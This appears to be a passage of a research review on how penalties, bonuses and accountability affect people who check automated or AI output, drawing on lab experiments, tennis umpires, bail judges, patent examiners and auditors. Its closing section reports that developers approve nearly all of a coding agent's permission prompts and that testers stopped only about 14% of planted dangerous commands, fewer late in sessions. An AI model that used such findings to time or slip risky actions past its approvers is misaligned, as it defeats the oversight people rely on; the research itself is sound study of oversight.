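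In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a more direct test, in which they imposed the accountability themselves. Cummings (2006) reports in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that participants who had to justify their strategies and outcomes in computerised flight trials overlooked fewer events, followed fewer wrong instructions and performed better overall. The benefit came from making people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An employer who scores reviewers on productivity makes them accountable for speed, which gives them a reason to check less.

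The effect did not carry over to professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Imposed accountability did not significantly change the pilots' performance, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for what happens in the cockpit and an experimenter's instruction added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and made fewer errors. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one from 1996, because the researchers did not assign the feeling at random.

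Later evidence on imposed accountability is thin. Wilkins cites a 2017 experiment by Shah and Bliss as a second case in which accountable people made fewer errors when supervising automation. In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both partners' scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Because the second group thought nobody was recording the game, the differences may come from being observed rather than from having to explain.

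### When stressing responsibility changed nothing

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) tested a message similar to one an employer might give staff. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard scored the applicants, supposedly with AI. For each job, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by clicking through to an applicant's details.

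One group received only basic instructions. A second group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. A third group read that similar systems make errors and that checking all the relevant information was essential.

The message about responsibility made participants feel more responsible. When asked whether they had checked for that reason, they averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 in the basic group. But they did not check significantly more, and their choices were no better. The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the basic group. Their choices were no better either, although they rated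 their own decisions more highly.

| | Basic instructions | Stressed responsibility | Warned of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Correct choices out of five, first task | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
| Correct choices out of five, second task | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.39 |
| Own decisions, rated out of five | 3.72 | 4.16 | 4.26 |

The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It had about 30 people in each group, enough to reliably detect only a fairly large effect, and the basic group already made more than four of the five correct choices. Even so, the result weakens one reading of the pilot study, that a feeling of accountability is enough to make people check. If it were, the students who felt more responsible should have opened noticeably more pages.

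Kupfer and colleagues also mention a flight-simulation study that tested whether adding a second person would reduce automation bias. Crews of two were as prone to it as people working alone. Teaching participants about the bias and encouraging them to verify worked better than only prompting them to verify.

### Answering for the outcome or for the process

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that their message failed because people decide better when they have to answer for how they reached a decision than when they have to answer for the result. Under outcome accountability, reviewers are judged by whether the output they approved turned out to be right, while under process accountability they are judged by what they did before approving it, such as which records they opened and why they accepted the answer. Judge Wingate's new requirement of a printed copy of every cited case applies to the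 process, unlike a fine for citing a nonexistent case, which punishes an outcome.

The economic models suggest why the process might matter more. A fine for missed errors has to grow as the AI improves, and in the running example it reaches about $167,000 when the AI is wrong 0.2% of the time. A supervisor could instead inspect one approval in twenty and fine any reviewer who can't show a proper check. A $200 fine is then enough to justify a $10 check, however rarely the AI fails, because the reviewer risks the fine on every unchecked output. This works only if the supervisor can tell a proper check from a faked one.

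The distinction does not fully explain the conflicting results, because both experiments mixed the two kinds. The hiring message told participants they would be asked about their reasoning and also stressed their responsibility for the choice. The successful flight experiment of 2000 asked participants to justify both their strategies and their outcomes. A more obvious difference is how easily people could see the mistakes. In the flight task, participants could spot a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge, whereas the recruiters had to open an applicant's file and compare it with a job description.

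Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know who will judge them. If they learn of it afterwards, they can only defend the decision they have already made. They can also adopt the judge's views if they know what those are. Office reviewers usually know who will judge them, and if that person is a manager who wants the backlog cleared, having to justify decisions may push them towards approval. Timing cannot explain the hiring result, however, because participants read the message before they began.

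### What a small bonus buys

The largest of these experiments offered a cash prize and found that it had almost no effect. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures by hand and modelled the wrong ones on real errors by language models. They scored only the workers' answers on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

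Half of the workers could win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth. They flagged slightly more figures than the others but were no more accurate. The bonus was small even for a job that paid £1.95. A worker with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence from it, for about nine minutes of checking. Beck and colleagues accept that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. They also suggest that the workers were already doing their best, and note that some sent messages saying they found the work motivating.

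A prize for the top tenth also gives little incentive to a worker who expects to finish in the middle, and it doesn't indicate which table deserves more attention. Money did make a difference in an earlier set of five experiments, in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI (Vasconcelos et al., 2023). They accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake, and more when the maze or the AI's explanation was harder to follow. Anyone can check a route through a maze by tracing it, so extra effort reliably helps catch errors.

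Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, compared two ways of targeting a bonus. They begin with a model of someone who can accept the AI's answer or work the problem out alone. That person accepts the AI's answer whenever

chance that the AI is right ≥ chance that the person is right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose that a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and working it out takes effort worth 1 penny. A person who thinks only about money would then accept an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than they are. If a wrong answer also cost £1, they would accept a gap of at most one percentage point.

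The experiment had 180 online participants, 60 under each of three payment rules. They had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories, and for each one they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The first group earned a flat rate for every correct answer. The second earned less for each correct answer but received a fixed bonus if they had solved it themselves. The third could earn a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low. Participants could earn at most £1.80 under all three rules, plus a £1 participation fee.

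| | Flat rate | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p if solved alone | 3p, plus 6p if solved alone when the AI's confidence was low |
| AI's answer accepted without an attempt | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| "Solved alone", but with the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
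| Images finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced the share of AI answers that participants accepted without attempting the task themselves. Under the targeted bonus, they accepted the AI's answer outright on about 10% of the images that carried a bonus and 45% of those that didn't, so the money clearly influenced where they made an effort.

More attempts did not lead to much higher accuracy. Some people under the fixed bonus chose to solve an image, typed in the answer the AI had given them and collected the extra 3 pence. One wrote that they would "take the additional bonus payment" when they and the AI agreed. Some matching answers were honest, since people who attempt more images will also reach the AI's answer on their own more often. Still, clicking "solve" was weak evidence that a person had thought about the image.

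The gain in accuracy under the targeted bonus is uncertain. Holstein and colleagues report it as statistically significant, using a method that gives more weight to participants with more complete and consistent results, but the overall improvement was only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would ordinarily be indistinguishable from chance. The improvement on images where people usually beat the AI was larger, at 0.25 standard deviations, but still modest for groups of this size.

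Participants under the targeted bonus also found the task more demanding and finished fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by images finished gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 under the flat rate and 17.0 under the fixed bonus. An employer who counts correct answers per hour would prefer the fixed bonus despite its lowest accuracy, but one who is liable for each wrong answer might prefer the targeted bonus, if its advantage in accuracy is real.

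### When an objection takes longer than an approval

Beck and colleagues found that a small extra task changed workers' behaviour more than a prize did. Half of the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The second group flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms.

The two changes roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% among those who had to type a correction and 66% among the rest, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Having to type a correction made people more willing to accept a figure, as the economic models predict when only objecting takes effort, but it did not make them worse at judging figures overall.

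Whether that matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. When a missed error is far more harmful than a false alarm, requiring reviewers to correct the errors they flag makes the system more dangerous, even if its accuracy stays the same. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging takes no more effort than approving. A medical director who must justify every overruled denial in writing, but not a signed one, has the same uneven workload.

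### What reviewers expect of the AI

Opinions about AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of their workers about AI and automation. The more sceptical workers missed fewer errors than the enthusiasts and were more accurate overall, though they raised more false alarms. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that help them find errors.

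Scepticism also had an unusual advantage in this experiment, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. If only 2% of 1,000 outputs were wrong, a reviewer who flagged an extra 10% of both correct and wrong outputs would catch two more errors and raise 98 more false alarms. Hiring sceptics to review a very reliable system could slow it down considerably for little benefit, unless they are also better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

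Half of the workers first saw three correct figures from the AI, and the other half first saw three wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to how well they judged the next seven, perhaps because they were judging every table afresh.

Longer exposure to a better system may have more effect. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications each, with AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those with the worse AI. The contracting paradox predicts this behaviour, although the experiment varied the AI's quality, not what the recruiters stood to lose.

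### Errors that effort does not reveal

Money and accountability can improve checking only if the reviewer can find the error. Holstein and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ho, Slivkins, Suri and Vaughan, which found that performance pay improves online work only on tasks where more effort leads to better results. The emissions experiment included both kinds of task, and the catch rate differed greatly between them.

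Workers caught 82% of figures with a simple slip, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, where the correct value was elsewhere in the same table. They caught only 31% of the wrong figures that required them to apply the reporting rules, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

Workers did worst on a table from BlackBerry. The AI's figure was correct, but to see this they needed to know that companies can calculate the emissions from their purchased electricity in two ways. Only 21% judged the figure correctly. Random guessing would have given 50%, so most workers had not simply guessed but had found an apparent discrepancy and wrongly rejected the figure.

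Beck and colleagues found that workers spent an average of 55 seconds on the tables they judged correctly and 55 seconds on those they got wrong. After adjustment for other factors, workers who spent longer on the whole task caught somewhat more errors but also raised more false alarms. A larger bonus might have helped workers catch some of the 18% of simple slips they missed, but it would probably have done little about the BlackBerry table, where extra vigilance could just as easily have reinforced the wrong answer.

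A low catch rate is therefore weak evidence of low motivation. Reviewers may miss two-thirds of a certain kind of error because they lack the knowledge to spot it, as with the errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. In that case, if their employer threatens them with a penalty, they may respond by flagging more of everything. Training or a specialist reviewer would do more good.

### From a few pence to a professional licence

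In the cash experiments, careless workers could at worst miss a bonus of a few pence; they could not lose anything they already had. People in many other experiments weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so a penalty might affect reviewers even where a bonus did not. A penalty can also be far larger than these bonuses. In Holstein and colleagues' formula, a very large penalty makes the effort of checking almost irrelevant, provided that the person believes a mistake will lead to it.

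The average loss from a penalty depends on how likely the penalty is. If a licence is worth $1 million in future earnings and a reviewer loses it for one in a hundred traced errors, the average loss per traced error is $10,000. This equals the sanction in the running example, which was too small to justify a $10 check.

Few people are likely to judge such a threat by the average loss it implies. Some will dread it and check everything, or refuse to approve anything doubtful. Others, who have never seen a colleague lose a licence, will ignore it. An experiment that pays 6 pence per answer shows how people respond to a frequent and nearly certain reward, but not which of these reactions to expect.

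Errors were also much more common in the laboratory than in the output of a good AI system. Four of the seven scored figures in the emissions task were wrong, so careful workers could find an error every minute or two. A reviewer whose system is wrong 0.2% of the time might work for days without finding one. None of the experiments with money at stake lasted long enough to show whether people keep checking that long without finding an error.

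In one respect, laboratory experiments may understate the effect of accountability. Kupfer and colleagues point out that participants expect the experimenter to evaluate them whatever their instructions, so the comparison group already feels somewhat responsible. An insurance doctor who signs denials in batches, with nobody tracking the mistakes, may be much less careful to begin with and have more room to improve.

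A large stake can also change which errors a reviewer is able to find. Someone who could lose their licence over a wrong emissions figure has good reason to learn the reporting rules, pay a specialist or decline to sign. The online workers, with about a minute per table and 75 pence at stake, could do none of these things.

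## Natural experiments in which the price of a mistake changed

Researchers use natural experiments to study people whose reputations and careers depend on their decisions. In these experiments, something outside the researchers' control, such as a new law or a new machine, changes the conditions for some decisions but not for similar ones, or changes them for everyone on a known date. Researchers then compare decisions made with and without the change. Because nobody assigned the change at random, they also have to rule out that something else that changed at the same time explains the difference.

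None of these cases directly tests fines for missed AI errors. Only the bail judges were deciding whether to follow an algorithm. The patent examiners and auditors approved other people's work, and tennis used a machine to check human calls.

### Tennis umpires after Hawk-Eye

Until 2006, umpires made the final decision on whether a ball in professional tennis had landed in or out. From March of that year, players at a growing number of tournaments could challenge a call, and the result from a camera system called Hawk-Eye was final. Its average error was 3.6 millimetres, about a twentieth of the width of the ball. The stadium's large screen showed the result to the players and the crowd. Organisers did not use Hawk-Eye to grade umpires in the first few years, so the main new consequence of a wrong call was embarrassment.

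Wrongly calling a ball out became more embarrassing for umpires than wrongly calling one in. A successful challenge to an "in" call ended the point, and the right player won it. When a challenge overturned an "out" call, play had already stopped, so the umpire had to decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, which often infuriated one of the players.

*Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 589 men's tennis matches in which players could challenge calls with 109 earlier matches in which Hawk-Eye recorded the ball only for broadcasters. In the earlier matches, umpires misjudged 0.6% of all bounces, but 13.9% of those within 100 millimetres of a line and 32.9% of those within 20 millimetres.

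After the change, the mistake rate on balls within 100 millimetres of a line fell by 1.1 percentage points, or 8%, but the drop is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the difficulty of the calls. There is much stronger evidence that umpires began to make different mistakes than the modest evidence that they became more accurate overall. Within 20 millimetres of a line, the share of balls they called in rose from 42.8% to 49%, although the share that actually landed in hardly changed. The mistake rate rose by 8.5 percentage points, or 34%, on balls that landed just out, and fell by about 4 points on balls that landed just in. Since about half of these balls land on each side, the overall mistake rate on the closest calls rose by roughly two percentage points.

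| Calls | Mistake rate before | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All balls within 100 mm of a line | 13.9% | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Serves within 100 mm | 13.7% | 0.0 |
| Other shots within 100 mm | 13.6% | −2.3 |
| Serves within 20 mm | 31.9% | +7.3 |
| Other shots within 20 mm | 32.5% | −3.1 (not significant) |

Comparing serves with other shots helps to separate effort from caution. An umpire knows when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land, so umpires were probably already watching serves as closely as they could. On the serves that landed closest to the line, they could change only how readily they called the ball out, and their mistakes rose by 22.9%. During the rest of a rally, an umpire's attention can wander. The threat of an embarrassing correction seems to have made umpires watch these shots more closely, and their mistakes on those landing within 100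 millimetres of a line fell by 17%.

Almog and colleagues also estimated that umpires disliked a wrong "out" call about 37% more when Hawk-Eye overturned it than when it went uncorrected. Umpires' dislike of a wrong "in" call did not change significantly when it was overturned. Almog and colleagues based these estimates on a model in which an umpire decides how much effort to put into watching and how sure to be before calling a ball out. They used the calls made before the change to estimate how burdensome umpires found attention, then worked out how unpleasant a public correction had to be to explain the calls made afterwards.

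The 37% applies only to calls that Hawk-Eye overturned. Players challenged about 45% of wrong "out" calls, so the average penalty for making one rose by about 17%. The challenge rate corresponds to the probability that a missed error is traced to a final reviewer. Even this fairly small, non-monetary increase in the expected penalty changed which mistakes experienced officials made.

The comparison is convincing mainly because behaviour changed so sharply at the line. Better training or faster players would have affected calls on both sides of it. The pool of umpires and the way organisers graded them also stayed the same. The main weakness is the small sample from before the change, with only seven tournaments and 556 balls within 20 millimetres of a line. The full shift took more than a year, so an employer who changes a penalty and checks the results a month later could miss most of the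 effect.

The effect was concentrated in the early rounds, where the umpires tend to be less skilled. Almog and colleagues point to a similar pattern among radiologists, where the less skilled more often diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients because missing a real case would be worse. People who struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones may have little choice but to favour the mistake with milder consequences.

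An umpire's "out" call is like a reviewer's decision to stop an AI's output. Hawk-Eye increased the penalty for wrongly calling a ball out, and umpires let more out balls through. This is the clearest evidence that penalizing one kind of error more than another changes which errors people make. A developer who halts a coding agent halfway through a job may face a similar problem, because the agent can't always resume where it stopped. But umpires learn within seconds whether they were right, and they see close calls throughout a match. Someone who approves a legal brief or an insurance denial may never learn whether it was wrong, and would probably respond to a new penalty more slowly.

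The umpires' extra mistakes did limited harm because players could have them corrected. In Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024), Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, says that final decisions are "way better" with Hawk-Eye than without it. When a final reviewer makes a mistake, there is usually nobody left to correct it.

### Bail judges with a recommendation to point to

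A change in Kentucky's bail courts may have reduced the consequences judges faced for one kind of mistake. After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge, who decides within minutes whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. The officer could tell the judge how a checklist algorithm rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again. The algorithm scored each defendant from 0 to 24, and the judge heard only whether the risk was low, moderate or high.

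In June 2011 a new state law kept the scores but added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk (a score below 14). A judge who disagreed only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

People can see a judge's mistake when someone the judge released commits a crime, but not when the judge jails someone who would have behaved well, because a person in jail has no chance to prove it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, argues that the recommendation made the visible kind of mistake less damaging for judges by letting them share the blame with the legislature.

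Suppose that half of the defendants who must put up money stay in jail. Jailing someone brings the judge 10 units of criticism, and releasing someone who then misbehaves brings 100. The judge can expect less criticism by demanding money from anyone with more than a 5% chance of misbehaving. If the recommendation cuts the 100 units to 50, that threshold rises to 10%, and the judge releases more people without learning anything new about them.

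Albright could test this because judges had access to the risk levels before the law changed. If recommendations worked only by informing judges, this one should have had little effect. Instead, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to put up money rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. The share did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation.

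The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some may have been getting this information for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she finds that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off, from 16% of cases to about 21% or 22%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66% to about 81%, for defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, even though any judge could see that they were low-risk.

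These results make it unlikely that judges were mainly responding to new information. They don't establish that judges wanted protection from blame, because Albright observed the decisions and not the blame judges expected. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they respect the legislature, because disagreeing meant having to give a reason, or because they took the recommendation as a sign of how much risk the public would accept. Her evidence on blame is anecdotal. In New York City, judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man was freed on low bail that was inconsistent with a risk assessment and later committed a deadly crime. A stronger test would be whether recommendations influence judges more when they are about to face an election.

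Other research makes the idea of cover plausible. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges using risk scores to manage their legitimacy under legal, bureaucratic and political pressures. Albright also cites a study of American immigration detention in which releases fell by half after the agency removed its algorithm's release recommendations. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

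The recommendation did not bind judges. Even after the 15-percentage-point increase from 31% to 46%, judges still demanded money in more than half of the cases where the law advised against it. The Intercept (2020) similarly reports that judges in many places appear to ignore such recommendations.

The same mechanism could weaken a penalty for missed AI errors. A reviewer who approves a wrong AI output can say that the system recommended it, while one who wrongly overrules the system takes the blame alone. This lowers the blame a reviewer can expect for a missed error and raises it for a false alarm, even if the written penalties stay the same. However, Kentucky's recommendation came from a state law, and a judge can probably blame a legislature more easily than a lawyer can blame a chatbot.

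Following a recommendation can be the right choice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But people also follow recommendations that are wrong. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that miscalculated sentencing recommendations still influenced the sentences that judges imposed.

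### Patent examiners with less time per application

Patent examiners resemble the reviewer who has to clear a queue. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office must grant it unless they find a reason to reject it. Finding a reason usually means searching older patents and scientific papers, while a grant needs almost no written justification. Rejecting an application therefore adds work, as typing corrections did for workers in the emissions experiment, but much more of it.

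Patent examiners get less time per application with each promotion. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study more than a million applications handled by about 9,000 examiners. They compared the same examiners at different stages of their careers, so the results do not simply reflect lenient examiners being promoted. Supervisors assign applications within each specialist group largely at random, so better applications are unlikely to explain why senior examiners grant more patents.

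| Pay grade | Hours per application in the artificial intelligence field | Grant rate compared with GS-7, in percentage points | The same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
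| GS-14, may sign all decisions alone | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

As the time per application fell by about half, examiners' grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 68%. They searched less and made fewer obviousness rejections, which take especially long to prepare. The European and Japanese patent offices were also less likely to approve the same inventions. This suggests many of the additional patents were weak, although a patent that fails abroad is not necessarily invalid in the United States.

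Shortage of time is the most convincing explanation for the rise in grant rates after promotions, though the loss of a second signature may have contributed at the highest grades. Promotions also bring higher pay and, near the top, the power to sign without a colleague's approval, either of which could make an examiner less careful. But grant rates also rose after lower-level promotions that did not affect who signed, and pay rises within a grade, which did not reduce examiners' time, brought no similar jump. Grant rates tended to fall when examiners stayed at the same grade for several years, then jumped again when a promotion cut their time.

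The promotions changed the burden of checking, not the penalty for granting an invalid patent, which appears to be small. The US Government Accountability Office's *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025) found that examiners can earn bonuses for output and speed but not for quality. One examiner said that people can get away with poor quality, but "if you don't meet [output] you are gone from the job".

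The formula for examiners' error rates makes a severe penalty even less likely. Supervisors are supposed to review at least two decisions per examiner each quarter, or about 6% of an examiner's work. They divide the number of reviewed decisions with a clear error by the total number of decisions the examiner issued, reviewed or not. An examiner who issues 130 decisions in a year and gets all eight of the reviewed ones wrong therefore has an error rate of about 6%. GAO found that examiners could pass on quality even when every reviewed decision contained an error. Supervisors could also leave some errors out of the calculation, and they did not have to choose decisions at random.

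The patent office itself gains financially from approvals. Wasserman told the US Senate that examination fees cover less than half the cost of examining applications, and that the office relies on other fees that it collects only when it grants a patent. In May 2025 the office had a backlog of more than 830,000 applications and was focusing on shortening waiting times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025).

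To improve quality, the patent office also increased examination time by an average of about 9% in 2019. The number of decisions that failed to meet legal requirements then fell by 27% between the 2020 and 2023 fiscal years, by the office's own count. In 2021 the office gave quality and output equal weight in examiners' appraisals. This change could have shown whether examiners check better when errors count more against them, but GAO found that the office never evaluated its effect.

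Many reviewers of AI output also have a quota, a default in favour of approval and few audits. The patent evidence suggests that a higher quota can raise approvals even among trained specialists who have hours for each case. A reviewer with 30 seconds per item has much less time to cut, so the effect may differ in size.

### Auditors who sign in their own name

An auditor checks a company's accounts and states whether investors can rely on them. A partner at the audit firm leads the work, but in many countries the report used to carry only the firm's name. The United Kingdom began requiring the partner to sign personally. Anyone who knew that an audit had failed could then almost certainly trace it to the partner, although the requirement did not create a new fine.

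British audits seem to have improved after the signature rule. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the rule, and also compared them with similar companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. According to the summary in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, companies made fewer unusual accruals, which are accounting entries that managers can use to flatter profits. Fewer companies met an earnings target, which can be another sign of manipulation. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information Environment*, found that financial analysts had better information after the rule, partly because audits had improved.

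Audit fees also rose significantly. Partners may have spent more hours checking, which was the purpose of the rule, or they may have charged more for the personal risk. Unusual accruals may have fallen because auditors found more manipulation or because they objected to more legitimate entries. The comparison with foreign companies helps rule out worldwide trends, but not other changes that affected only British firms around the time of the financial crisis.

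The American rule was weaker. In December 2015 the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), adopted a form that discloses the partner's name, but it did not require the partner to sign the audit report personally. The securities regulator published the form for comment (SEC, 2016). Cunningham and colleagues found weaker results from this change than Carcello and Li had found in Britain, and studies of other countries have had mixed results.

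A signature may make partners feel more responsible than a name on a separate form does. The American partners may also have had less to gain from being more careful, because inspectors and their own firms could already identify them. According to *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, audit firms made a similar argument to regulators before the rule took effect, saying that naming partners would have no effect because audits are team efforts that already undergo internal checks and official inspections.

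Naming one person may also weaken the checks that others provide. Partners who share a firm's reputation have a reason to watch each other's work. The model in *What's in a Name?* shows that this incentive can shrink when a bad audit mainly harms the named partner. The overall effect on quality is then uncertain, unless higher fees, outside inspections or a change in how the firm shares its income restore the incentive. An employer who names one final reviewer for each AI output could face the same problem if colleagues stop looking for errors.

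The PCAOB found that in about 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support the opinion, up from 29% two years earlier (SEC, 2024). This shows that American auditors still often sign before finishing the work, even though their names are public and they know that inspectors may examine their files. We can't tell from these figures what the naming rule achieved, because nobody knows what the rate would have been without it.

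The threat of inspection may now be weakening. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) describes cuts at the PCAOB and argues that its inspectors may be under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms. If that is right, American audit partners will face weaker consequences for missed errors, even though their names remain public.

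### Conference reviewers whose own papers are at risk

In 2025 and 2026 some AI conferences began rejecting papers by researchers who had neglected their reviewing duties. Many reviewers for these conferences also submit their own work, so organisers can impose a serious penalty without fining anyone. A rejection can delay publication by months. Organisers can also trace a bad review easily, because they know who wrote each one.

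They can't as easily tell what counts as negligence. A missing or two-line review is obvious, but a long, polite one may come from someone who never checked the proofs. The penalty therefore gives reviewers a much stronger reason to submit something that looks adequate than to find a paper's errors. It might even encourage some to let a chatbot write the review.

It is unclear whether reviews have improved. A rise in complete and punctual reviews would show that the threat of a penalty had improved the behaviour organisers can see. To find out whether reviewers check more carefully, organisers could submit papers with planted errors and apply the penalty to only some reviewers.

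### Telling more effort from more caution

The tennis study could separate effort from caution because Hawk-Eye revealed both wrong "in" calls and wrong "out" calls. Researchers had much less data on errors in the other cases. Kentucky's records do not show how a jailed defendant would have behaved after release. Research on patents and audits mostly measures bad work that got through, and rarely good work that a reviewer wrongly held up.

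An employer who counts only missed errors also can't tell whether a reviewer is reading more carefully or just stopping more outputs. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 AI outputs are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 12 of them and wrongly stops 49 correct ones. After the employer introduces a penalty for missed errors, the reviewer catches 16, so missed errors fall from eight to four. If the reviewer is reading more carefully, false alarms need not rise. But the reviewer could also catch 16 by reading no more carefully and stopping anything that seems doubtful. Under the standard signal-detection model, false alarms would then rise from 49 to about 140.

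The second reviewer may still be worth having if a missed error could kill someone and a false alarm only causes a short delay. But in an office with a backlog to clear, managers will probably respond to 140 false alarms by discouraging objections, and some of the missed errors will return.

The tennis results suggest that a penalty increases effort mainly where people can give the task more attention. Umpires improved on ordinary rally shots, which they could watch more closely, but on fast serves near the line they mostly traded one kind of error for another. A reviewer who skims AI output that they could easily check can likewise improve by looking more closely. If a reviewer already reads every line but lacks the time or knowledge to judge it, a heavier penalty will mostly change how often they reject the output.

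## How often reviewers catch errors in systems already in use

When people sign off on AI output, usually nobody counts the errors they miss. A few organisations have counted, and the clearest figures come from software development. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. A bad command may delete the user's own files, but the user is not fined for approving it carelessly.

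### Developers approving an agent's commands

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them for a whole task.

Rejecting a plan disrupts little because the agent hasn't started work. A permission prompt interrupts a job that the developer wants finished, and it may be one of hundreds that day. Developers also reject plans as a matter of taste, so 39% is not an error rate. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would go on to do. Someone who has argued over the plan may then approve the commands without checking them, although a command can do damage that the plan didn't mention.

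The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see, and many users have stopped looking at commands altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. About 5% had allowed every command, and another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

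Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out how many dangerous commands reviewers approve. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

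Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the dangerous command, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The danger was apparently detectable, since an automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 commands that the checker let through, the testers stopped only 6.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts, and most prompts are probably harmless. If the testers rejected harmless commands about as often, they were only about two percentage points more likely to stop a dangerous command than a safe one late in a long session.

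Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Fatigue or habit may explain the decline, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been fast clickers from the start.

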